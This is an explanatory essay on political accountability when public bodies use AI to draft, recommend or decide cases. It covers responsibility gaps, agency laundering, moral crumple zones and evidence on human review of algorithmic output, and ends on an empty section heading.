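# Political accountability when AI shapes public decisions

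## How officials are held to account, and where AI enters

Political accountability means that people who hold public power must explain how they use it to others who can question them and, if the explanation is inadequate, overrule or remove them. In a democracy, they answer mainly to voters, legislatures and courts. These arrangements developed around human officials, but governments now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to summarise files, draft letters and advice, score applications, recommend outcomes and, in some programmes, decide cases outright.

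The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model that picks out claims for Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit, for review, though it says staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The Home Office may be investigated over its use of AI in asylum processing, PYMNTS reported in *UK Home Office Scrutinized For AI Use in Asylum Cases* (2026). The UK's Committee on Standards in Public Life concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards* (2020, updated 2024) that the country's principles for people in public office did not need rewriting for AI, but that AI challenges three of them in particular: openness, accountability and objectivity.

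### Actor, forum and consequences

People use "accountability" loosely, often as a synonym for good government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens compared the word, used this way, to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower definition that researchers have widely adopted. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be one official or a whole agency, and the forum can be a superior, a minister, a parliamentary committee, a court or an audit office.

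The relationship runs through three stages:

1. **Information.** The actor tells the forum what it did, how, and with what results, and after a failure it usually has to justify itself as well.
2. **Questioning.** The forum probes the account, asking whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate.
3. **Judgement and consequences.** The forum approves or condemns. Consequences range from fines and lost office to a reversed decision or a ruined reputation.

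The last stage requires only that consequences be possible. A minister who survives a hostile hearing has still given an account, because the hearing could have gone against them. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, often cannot punish anyone but can report to a parliament that can.

The definition leaves out several things that people often count as accountability, including transparency. A department that publishes a list of its algorithms has provided material for the information stage, but nobody has held it to account until a specific forum asks about the list. Public consultation before a policy begins is also excluded, since accountability in Bovens's sense concerns past conduct.

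Political accountability also differs from moral responsibility and legal liability, although all three can fall on the same person. Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame, which usually depends on whether they knew what they were doing and had control over it. Legal liability concerns whether the law imposes a penalty or a duty to compensate. A minister who took office last week may have to explain last year's error to parliament without being blameworthy or liable for it. An official who blocks a claim out of spite is to blame even if no forum ever hears of it. A court can cancel a refusal as unlawful without finding that any individual did wrong.

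### The chain of delegation

Voters cannot run a benefits system themselves, so they delegate power to elected representatives. In a parliamentary system, the representatives pass most of it to a cabinet of ministers, and the ministers pass much of theirs to civil servants and agencies. Accountability runs in the opposite direction. Officials answer to the minister, the minister answers to parliament under the convention of ministerial responsibility, and representatives answer to voters at elections. Bovens points out that everyone in the middle of this chain both gives and receives accounts. A minister, for example, is the forum to which the department answers and an actor who answers to parliament. Only the voters at one end and the front-line officials at the other have a single role.

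Courts are outside the chain of delegation, and their power to demand an account from officials comes from law. A court judges whether a decision was lawful, while a legislature may care more about whether it was wise, fair or worth the money, so a decision can satisfy one and not the other.

An AI system joins the chain of accountability at the official's end. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) defines automated decision-making as delegation, in which a human, who can be held accountable, hands a cognitive or decisional task to a designed process of computation. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) note in *Follow the Norm* that AI systems lack the legal personhood to serve as a real actor. A model can generate text that reads like an explanation, and *Follow the Norm* proposes using such text as evidence in audits, but somebody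 else has to give the account because the model has no office to lose and no duty to appear. Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, places the responsibility on the people who build, buy and use the system. The responsibility gap is the problem of whether one of them can always fairly take the blame.

An AI supplier works under contract and is neither elected nor appointed to office, yet its engineers make choices that shape policy. Busuioc gives fairness as an example. A risk score cannot satisfy every reasonable definition of fair treatment at once, so its designer has to favour one over another, and may do so without any public official noticing. Trade secrecy can then prevent the department that bought the system from seeing how it works. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) adds that restrictive procurement contracts can make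 it hard for public workers even to seek information about the model they use.

Goldsmith and Yang (2025) argue in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* that AI redistributes officials' discretion across levels of an organisation, whereas much earlier writing asked whether technology shrinks or enlarges it. For instance, a manager who sets the cut-off for a risk score settles with one decision a matter that hundreds of caseworkers used to judge claim by claim.

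### Drafting, recommending and deciding

How much of the official's task passes to the machine varies a great deal, and it helps to separate three uses.

In *drafting*, AI produces text that an official then uses, such as a summary of a file, a briefing for a minister or a letter to a claimant. Australia's Department of Social Services says its uses of AI include summarising documents and transcripts of Senate Estimates, the hearings at which senators question departments about spending. According to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services* page, the department has committed to having a person check every output before anyone acts on it.

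In *recommending*, AI suggests an outcome or a priority and an official decides. In the DWP trial, for example, the model picks the claims and staff decide what to do about them. Drafting and recommending both lead to what are known in this field as AI-assisted decisions. Busuioc found in 2020 that public-sector algorithms most commonly worked this way, informing a person who made the final decision.

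In *deciding*, the output takes effect without an official considering the individual case. This does not require sophisticated technology. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) describes American state benefits platforms, including Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS, that apply hand-coded eligibility rules. Caseworkers often reviewed samples of the output before it became final. When these platforms failed, it was usually because someone had coded a rule wrongly.

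These uses overlap. A summary that omits the only favourable medical letter can steer a decision as much as an explicit recommendation. If officials accept every recommendation, the system is in effect making the decisions, and accepting them without exercising any independent judgement is rubber-stamping. The technique a system uses also matters. Rystrøm and colleagues object to sorting systems by role alone because a "suggesting" system might produce a single number or several paragraphs of prose, which an official can check in very different ways. Their review of 91 prominent papers on AI in government found that 41% drew conclusions more general than the system under study could support.

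### Scores, language models and two kinds of error

A *predictive score* is a number that estimates how likely an outcome is. Developers give a program records of past cases with known outcomes. The program calculates how much weight to give each feature of a case, then applies those weights to new cases. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, for example, scores families from 1 to 20 for risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses a fairly simple statistical method, and auditors can read the weights. A large neural network can have millions of weights across many layers of calculation, and even its engineers may be unable to trace why it produced a high score. With both methods, the score reflects a pattern among past cases and is not a finding about the person whose case the official is deciding.

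A *language model* is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) explains that the model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. It selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the selection involves chance, the same request may produce different answers. Departments usually get such models from outside companies and adapt them with instructions in ordinary language. Rystrøm and colleagues observe that this makes adoption easy but leaves the provider in control of the training data and design.

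Language models sometimes *hallucinate*, meaning they present false content as fact, such as a source that does not exist. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace this to two causes in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. First, some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer them from the rest of its training. They calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after its initial training. Second, most of the tests developers use to measure progress give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses tends to score better than one that avoids errors by declining to answer.

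New York City's MyCity chatbot, which was supposed to help business owners follow the law, wrongly told them that employers could take a cut of workers' tips. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) reports an audit by the Open Data Institute that put tens of thousands of public-service questions to leading models. The audit found that some answers were inaccurate and that models repeatedly failed to indicate the limits of their information. Error rates soon go out of date because models change quickly. Such errors are awkward for accountability because a false sentence reads just like the true ones around it.

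*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's online text, describes it as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a system. The article requires companies that supply high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing those systems to stay aware of this bias, especially when a system provides information or recommendations for human decisions.

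### One refusal, followed along the chain

Suppose Ana Reed applies for a housing benefit and the department turns her down. For each step below, a forum could later ask someone for an explanation.

1. **The rule.** Parliament has barred anyone with savings above a fixed limit. Voters can ask their representatives why, and parliament can ask the minister whether the limit still makes sense.
2. **The purchase.** Senior officials bought a scoring tool and a language model. Auditors or a parliamentary committee can ask what tests they ran first.
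3. **The design.** The supplier's engineers trained the score on old claims, and it treats frequent changes of address as a sign of error. They could explain this, if the contract or a legal order obliges them to.
4. **The cut-off.** A manager decided that the tool should recommend refusal for every claim that scores above 80 out of 100. The manager can explain why 80.
5. **The summary.** Reed has moved three times in two years, and her claim scores 84. The language model condenses her file for the caseworker and adds a savings account that does not exist. Someone in the department can explain who was supposed to compare summaries with the original documents.
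6. **The decision.** The caseworker sees the score, the recommendation and the summary, and refuses the claim. A court can ask what the caseworker considered.
7. **The letter.** The language model drafts a letter telling Reed that her savings exceed the limit, and the caseworker sends it. A court can ask whether those were the real grounds.

Reed's challenge would probably reach the last three steps, which involve her file. The first four concern thousands of claimants, so an auditor or a committee is better placed to examine them. Each forum may see a part of the process that looks tolerable on its own.

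The right to ask questions also doesn't guarantee an informative answer. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* record (2026) shows that in July 2026 the Conservative MP Helen Whately asked how many staff at the Department for Work and Pensions were in teams considering AI's impact on the social security and welfare system. About seven weeks later, the department replied that teams in policy, operations and digital work were considering the matter, but it gave no number. The question was about planning, and nothing suggests that the department was hiding a failure, but a forum that receives such an answer has little to judge.

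### Where each use puts the strain

Busuioc examined public-sector AI at each of Bovens's three stages and found problems at all of them. Problems at one stage add to those at the next, because people who cannot learn how a result came about cannot question it well, and people who cannot locate the error struggle to get it corrected. However, the three uses of AI do not affect every stage equally.

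Drafting mainly strains the information stage, because a machine now writes part of the account. In Reed's case the summary and the letter agree, and anyone who reads only those two will find the refusal well founded. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that a language model's explanation may not reflect the real basis of a decision, however authoritative it sounds. This strain is the easiest of the three to relieve, provided the department keeps the original documents and someone reads them.

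When AI recommends a decision, the difficulty moves to the questioning stage. The caseworker can truthfully report that the score was 84 and that refusal seemed right, but cannot explain why the score was 84. Busuioc argues that a forum must examine both how the algorithm reached its output and what part that output played in the person's decision. The second may be harder to establish, since people are poor judges of how much a number has swayed them. Busuioc warns that human review risks becoming "a hollow check" if the official has little insight into how the system works.

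When a system makes the decision itself, judgement and consequences are the parts of accountability most affected. Information may even improve, since a system of hand-coded rules can record each rule it applied, which most caseworkers don't do. But if the system had refused Reed's claim by itself, no official would have considered it, and the forum would have no individual conduct in her case to judge. It would have to turn to the people who wrote, bought and approved the system, perhaps years earlier and with no particular claimant in mind. AI agents, which carry out many steps towards a goal with little supervision, make this harder still, because there may be no single moment at which anyone or anything decided. A court can still hold the department as a body to account, cancel the refusal and order it to reconsider the claim, but finding a person who should answer for the refusal is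 much more difficult.

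## How responsibility spreads among officials, systems and suppliers

Long before governments used AI, it was often hard to hold any one official morally responsible for the result of a policy, because many officials had contributed to it in different ways. Thompson (1980), a political theorist, called this the *problem of many hands*. He thought that two common responses, blaming whoever is in charge and blaming the organisation as a whole, both distort the idea of responsibility. He proposed asking whether each official helped to cause the outcome and whether they have a good excuse.

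Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, argues that investigators have a better chance of identifying the individuals responsible if they describe the failure precisely. It may be impossible to name anyone who caused "the environmental harm" of an oil spill, but easier to name the people who skipped the usual safety precautions when drilling the well. Failing to foresee exactly who would make a mistake is also a weak excuse for a manager, because a competent manager should expect common kinds of mistake. Thompson criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for refusing to single out individuals. It blamed a "failure of imagination", among other things, which gave reformers little idea which jobs to redesign. An inquiry that blamed "the algorithm" for a bad public decision would leave them with the same problem.

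Thompson admits that, under the method, everyone's share of the blame after a disaster can add up to far less than the harm seems to call for. AI brings in more contributors, such as engineers, data analysts and testers. According to one influential argument, it also creates harms for which nobody is to blame.

### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, introduced the responsibility gap as a problem about machines that learn. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, reasons roughly as follows:

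1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to act differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for normal use and the manufacturer answers for defects. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
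3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works. Its manufacturer cannot predict what it will do, and no manual can tell the operator.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control, and it would be unjust to hold either responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer built the system correctly, but a system that learns by trial and error will inevitably make some mistakes. Matthias thinks society is unlikely to give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work, so he expects the responsibility gap to widen.

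### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that "responsibility" covers several things and that Matthias was writing about only one of them, blame. They distinguish four gaps:

- *Culpability*: nobody is fairly to blame for a harm, such as a car crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented.
- *Moral accountability*: people cannot explain their own actions to one another. A doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis, for example, may be unable to tell the patient what it was based on.
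- *Public accountability*: citizens cannot get an explanation for what a public agency has done.
- *Active responsibility*: people who build or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out.

The public accountability gap matters most to voters, legislatures and courts. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace it partly to the shift of discretion away from front-line staff. When an agency moves casework into software, many judgements pass to the IT experts who translate legislation into code and the analysts who choose the data. These people often work for private companies, and even when they are public employees, the public and the courts usually cannot see their work. Agencies also exchange much more data than they used to, so a mistake in one office can harm someone dealing with another, and that person may struggle to find out whom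 to ask.

A more transparent model would close only part of the accountability gap. A department could understand every line of its software and still be unable to explain a refusal, because a contract forbids disclosure or because nobody knows which agency supplied a wrong figure. The gap can also arise without machine learning. Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic to calculate welfare debts, by averaging people's annual income.

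### How well the argument holds up

Matthias's strongest claim is that blame requires control. It would be unfair to condemn a caseworker for an error that nobody could have detected. But people can owe an explanation without being to blame. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, discusses a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. It would be callous of the driver to say that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they took all reasonable care. On this view, AI makes a great many people responsible, and the difficulty is dealing with so many of them.

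The duty to answer is broader still for public officials, who take it on along with the power of their post and must answer even for a predecessor's errors. This covers many of the cases that worried Matthias, because a department nearly always has someone in charge. However, it guarantees only that somebody will answer. Thompson observes that political leaders who "take responsibility" typically suffer few consequences, and that the ritual often cuts short the search for those who made the mistakes.

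The claim that learning machines make foresight impossible is weaker, at least for governments. Many public systems apply fixed rules, which Matthias agrees people can inspect and correct. Engineers can also finish training a model and test it before an agency uses it. Matthias rejects the reply that a manufacturer can at least predict how often a machine will fail, because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. That is true of any single case, but governments decide many cases and can estimate how many will go wrong. Suppose a department handles 100,000 claims a year and tests show that its system gets 2% of them wrong. The department can expect about 2,000 wrong decisions. It does not know which claimants will suffer, but it knows enough to fund a quick appeals process, and it can hardly claim the errors were unforeseeable if it fails to do so.

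Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025), in *Mele's Digital Zygote*, are more pessimistic about foresight but still reject the gap. A neural network starts from random numbers and learns from randomly chosen batches of data, and its training can end in any of a huge number of states. They conclude that nobody can separate its foreseeable outputs from its unforeseeable ones, so developers would have to be responsible for everything the network does or for nothing. But they think the same is true of human actions, in which case the technology has not created a new problem. The argument has a serious drawback, because it also casts doubt on ordinary judgements of negligence. The simpler reply seems enough for a department that has measured its error rate.

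The most direct objection is that somebody chose to use the system. Officials can't control each output, but they decide whether to buy a tool, what to use it for and when to switch it off. Matthias partly concedes this in his footnotes, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling risky lifts without proper warnings. He answers that there may be no safer alternative. That is plausible for a remote clinic with no pathologist, another of his examples, but much less so for a benefits office that processed claims by hand for decades. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, describes a related reply by the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who compares machines to subordinates. Managers can be responsible for what their staff do without controlling every action, and the same could apply to the machines they supervise.

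An official who approved a tool after thorough tests may have acted reasonably even if it later harmed someone. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare such cases to bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everyone took proper precautions, and think society can accept some harms of this kind. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in responsibility are acceptable but object that the comparison assumes what it needs to prove, because engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, while for AI this is still in dispute.

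In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a gap in responsibility. As Danaher summarises the argument, if we can trace a harm to a human, that person is responsible. If we can't, and the machine is not the kind of thing we can blame, it makes no sense to demand that somebody bear responsibility, so nothing is missing. Tigard also points out that people often fail to give adequate reasons for their decisions, perhaps because of biases they are unaware of, yet we still demand answers from them. In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) agree that gaps in knowledge and control are routine in human life, and argue that responsibility would make no sense if such gaps were enough to remove it.

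These replies make it doubtful that AI has created a new kind of moral problem. They are less help to a claimant who has lost her benefit and cannot find anyone able to tell her why. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the AI responsibility gap reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether groups can be responsible. The first seems about right for government, where people did contribute to the decision, but it is hard to find them and work out what each did.

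### Gaps that might be welcome

Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are worth having, although most writers on the subject assume they are bad. He focuses on tragic choices, in which every option breaks a real obligation, such as choosing between two patients when there is only one ventilator. People cope by persuading themselves that there was a right answer, by leaving the decision to somebody else, or by deciding and living with the guilt. Leaving the decision to a machine may relieve some of the psychological and moral burden, but only if we accept that nobody will be fully responsible. Danaher adds that this is only sometimes an advantage and that some systems make tragic choices worse.

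A housing officer with one flat and ten desperate families might be glad of such a system. But someone still has to decide how many points a family gets for a disabled child or for each year on the waiting list, and the nine families who miss out can reasonably ask why. Danaher's case is therefore stronger for gaps in guilt than for gaps in public accountability, because the officer can be free of guilt while the department continues to explain and defend the points.

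### Hiding behind the system

Responsibility can spread without anyone intending it to, but officials may also use a system to escape blame. The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call this *agency laundering* in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019). Someone who is responsible for an outcome gives a technology or process a part in producing it, then lets that part make it harder for people to get an explanation. Their examples include risk scores in criminal sentencing and algorithms that evaluate schoolteachers.

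Agency laundering does not require a lie. If the manager in Ana Reed's case tells her that "the system recommended refusal", the statement is true but omits that the manager chose the cut-off. "Responsibility gap" describes this case poorly, because the manager is responsible and is avoiding the question. To tell laundering from innocent confusion, a committee or court could ask whether officials saw warnings about the tool, whether they asked how it worked, and whether they described it differently in private.

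In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies calls a broader pattern an *accountability sink*. An organisation hands a decision to a rulebook or procedure, so the employee who hears a complaint cannot change the result, and the people who could change it never hear the complaint. Airline gate staff, for instance, face angry passengers but did not write the policy that stranded them. Unlike agency laundering, which a particular person does, an accountability sink can develop without anyone planning it. It can also be convenient for managers, who then have little reason to fix it.

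Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, use the similar term "ethics sink" for a responsibility gap that people overlook because they mistakenly treat a machine as a responsible agent. They argue that ethics sinks result from design decisions and are not a necessary consequence of AI. If they are right, an agency that knowingly leaves one in place bears considerable blame, even if it didn't intend to hide anything.

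### What the supplier knows

Contracts can produce the same effect. When a department buys an AI system, the supplier does the technical work and so knows most about the system, but the department keeps the formal power to decide claims and the duty to defend its decisions. Schmitz and Bryson note that companies now commonly sell access to a model through an online interface that hides how it works. The department may never see the training data or the supplier's test results. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention two commercial reasons for this secrecy, the fear of industrial espionage and the wish to keep customers dependent on the supplier for support.

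A legislature that questions the department may then learn nothing beyond what the contract says. In the United States, according to Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018), which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite, private contractors working on state welfare systems were unable or unwilling to explain the systems' mistakes. The difference matters because a clause that requires disclosure can deal with a contractor who is unwilling to explain, but it doesn't help if the contractor doesn't know.

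It is also harder for a government to impose consequences on a supplier it depends on. Schmitz and Bryson warn that a provider might go bankrupt or lose interest in its product, and that an AI system could be used to blackmail a government that depends on it. A department in that position cannot easily threaten to cancel the contract. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap would mean tackling companies like Google and Apple.

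Departments can partly check a system without knowing the supplier's secrets. Schmitz and Bryson recommend that staff compare what goes into a system with what comes out. For example, if a tool is supposed to highlight where two documents disagree, an official can read both and see whether it did. Comparing Reed's file with the language model's summary would have exposed the made-up savings account. This method works less well for a risk score, because nothing in a single file shows whether a score of 84 is correct. To check a score, the department needs records of how many similar claims turned out to be wrong, and it should secure the right to collect and use those records before it signs the contract.

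### Four contributions to one stopped payment

Suppose a department uses a system that automatically stops housing benefit when a claim's risk score reaches 80. Daniel Osei's claim starts with 40 points for ordinary reasons. Four people, each working for a different organisation, then do something that adds 15 points:

- An engineer at the supplier trains the model in a way that penalises frequent moves.
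- An analyst at the tax authority sends an old record of a job that Osei has lost.
- A clerk at the local council types in the wrong rent.
- A manager in the department adds points for every claim from Osei's postcode, after a fraud case there.

Osei's score comes to 100 and his payments stop. Without any one of the four contributions, his score would have been 85 and he would still have lost the money, but without any two it would have been 70 and he would have been paid. An investigator who asks only whether each person alone could have prevented the harm would therefore find none of the four responsible.

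Some legal theorists count an act as a cause if it was a necessary part of at least one set of conditions that would have been enough to produce the result. Here the starting score and any three of the four contributions would have been enough, and each of the three would have been needed, so all four people count as causes. On Kiener's view, a person who contributed only slightly to a harm may still have to answer for it, and each person's responsibility does not shrink as more people contribute. The four would answer differently, though, because the analyst and the clerk made mistakes that they should correct, while the engineer and the manager made choices that they might be able to defend.

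A fifth person, who never touched Osei's file, approved a system that stops payments before any official has looked at the case. That person could have prevented the harm single-handedly by requiring a check. Thompson's remedy for the problem of many hands is to appoint named overseers to watch for such weaknesses and get them fixed, so that everyone knows whom to blame next time. He admits the irony of adding more hands. Osei's department could make one official responsible for reviewing a sample of stopped payments each week. That official would need access to the supplier's test results and the authority to suspend the system. Otherwise, the official could become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

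## Front-line officials who check AI output and take the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the person operating an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when it fails, even though they had little control over what went wrong. This protects the technology's reputation at the person's expense.

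### A reactor, an airliner and a test car

Elish's earliest case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. No instrument in the control room showed the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks a front-page headline blamed human error. It later came out that managers had tolerated a clogging filter for weeks and had told staff to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

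Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall. The stall warning made things worse, because it stopped when the nose was so high that the computer rejected the readings, and started again whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake. News reports focused on the crew, although Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other planes.

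Elish points to a rule that helps explain this. Regulators treat an autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so when the handover goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed.

In the third case, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in safety features were off because Uber's system was driving. The local police chief said early on that Uber was probably not at fault but that the safety driver might face charges. The driver had been looking down and may have been streaming a television programme. Elish objects that attention stops with operators like this one and never reaches the people who designed the job, though she doesn't claim the operators did nothing wrong.

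Operators do not always take the blame when a system fails. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer rather than the technician. Elish suggests this was partly because the technician had no way of noticing the fault, and partly because months of investigation had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the story broke.

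### From the control room to the benefits office

These cases are about accidents, and Elish's evidence is mostly American news coverage and official reports. A caseworker's situation differs because a benefits system gives no warning when it makes a mistake. A wrong refusal looks like a correct one, and the error may come to light months later, if the claimant appeals. In that respect, the situation is closer to the Therac-25 case, where the operator escaped blame.

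The caseworker who refused Ana Reed's claim gets the blame because she had formal authority to reject the system's recommendation and her signature in the file proves that she approved it. The blame is unfair because she had four minutes for the claim and could not see how the system had arrived at 84. The file probably doesn't record either of these limits.

In a similar case, Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reports that all three companies behind the technology blamed the police officers who had used it. The police chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed a horrible investigation, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. The same chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the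 time. The detective should have looked for other evidence before making an arrest, but the chief gave detectives a tool he knew was nearly always wrong.

Review can shift blame from whoever approved a system to the official who checks its output. Suppose a department runs 1,000 claims through a system that gets 50 of them wrong, and a reviewer has to approve every result. The reviewer catches 20 of the errors, which cuts the error rate from 5% to 3% and matters a great deal to those 20 claimants. But the reviewer has approved the other 30. Anyone investigating those errors will first ask why the reviewer signed, instead of going straight to whoever approved the system. The reviewer appears to have failed more often than not, even though the system made all 50 errors.

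A reviewer could easily miss 30 errors. Nineteen of every 20 results are correct, so checking usually feels like a waste of time. The work takes about 83 hours at five minutes a claim and 500 hours at half an hour. A department that bought the system to save money will be tempted to allow only five minutes.

Review can also do harm. If the reviewer overturns 25 correct results, the department ends up with 55 errors, more than the system would have made alone. To judge whether review is worthwhile, we therefore need to know how many errors the reviewer adds as well as how many they catch.

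### What reviewers actually catch

Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official papers that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, which an agency can get around by having someone click "approve". Others require that officials remain free to depart from the output. The strictest require "meaningful" oversight. None of these defines the term, but they generally call for reviewers who can override the system, understand it and consider other evidence.

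The research that Green reviewed is discouraging on all these points. People override algorithms, but often in the wrong cases. In several parts of the United States, for example, judges frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants, and they were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. Explanations of how an algorithm reached its result sometimes made people trust it more even when it was wrong. Training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it. Police in London who used live facial recognition overestimated how often its matches were correct by a factor of about three.

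Green also sees a problem with the idea itself, because agencies buy these systems expecting them to predict better than staff do, then ask the same staff to find the systems' mistakes. Staff can also find it harder to judge whether a system's prediction is right than to make their own.

However, one experiment found no automation bias, in the sense that participants were no more inclined to follow an algorithm than a human expert. Each participant saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher, and was told that either an algorithm or a human expert had made it. A second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background and found *selective adherence*, meaning that people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped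 minority, whether the prediction came from a person or a machine. When the researchers repeated the test with Dutch civil servants, shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm, the stereotype effect did not appear.

These results suggest that people may defer to a trusted colleague as readily as to a computer. But a computer system can be used on every claim in the country, and no colleague advises on that many. If the system makes the same mistake in thousands of files, even ordinary deference will let many errors through.

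Field evidence shows that officials' willingness to overrule an algorithm depends heavily on their workplace. In 2014 Poland's job centres began using an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to the Berlin research institute HIIG, 2% of people fell into the first profile, 65% into the second and 33% into the third. The computer-based interview allowed only fixed answers, including 22 possible obstacles to finding work. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that clerks were reluctant to overrule the algorithm, though many were critical of it. The paper attributes this partly to unclear policy, electronic surveillance, management and working conditions. Some clerks found ways around the system without openly correcting it. This may have helped individual claimants,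 but it hid the algorithm's faults from anyone who relied on official figures for overrides.

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied what happened when the county's screening tool displayed some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation based on a wrong score, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Green accepts this as counterevidence. Staff probably did better because they also had information from the call and the family's records, which would make a strange score stand out.

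Reviewers in the same job can also differ widely in skill. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. These better judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to dramatic recent events. A department that looked only at average performance would miss the reviewers who are very good at this work, and whom it might be able to learn from.

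### Checking what a language model writes

Most of this research predates officials' use of language models and concerns scores and recommendations. There is much less evidence about officials who review a model's prose, and some of the best comes from outside government. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a randomised trial with 758 management consultants. When they used AI for a task beyond its abilities, the quality of their judgement fell by 19 percentage points, which the researchers attributed to overreliance. The consultants used GPT-4, now several generations old, so the figure is a poor guide to how often today's models fail, but it is better evidence of how people respond to a convincing wrong answer.

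*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* also suggests why such answers convince people. In its own tests, which covered a limited range of models and subjects, language models tended to drop warnings about cause and effect when they gave practical advice. A model might recommend a policy because two things rose together, without mentioning that one may not have caused the other. Unlike a risk score, which at least looks like an estimate, a confident paragraph doesn't remind the reviewer that it is uncertain.

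Language models can also change how officials work together. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* notes that child-welfare caseworkers have traditionally discussed ambiguous cases with colleagues and supervisors, and concludes that language models do not replicate this process. If a caseworker consults a model instead, fewer people might notice a mistake, and the caseworker is easier to blame for it.

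Some officials use AI without telling their employer. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people involved with AI in the UK public sector in the summer of 2025. Several said that council staff were secretly using tools such as ChatGPT, sometimes pasting in sensitive case notes despite national guidance against it. An official who does this has broken the rules and can fairly expect to answer for it. But nobody else can check output they don't know about, and a council that demands faster work but offers no approved tool has helped to create the problem, even if it can truthfully say that it never authorised the use.

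### When a recommendation protects the official

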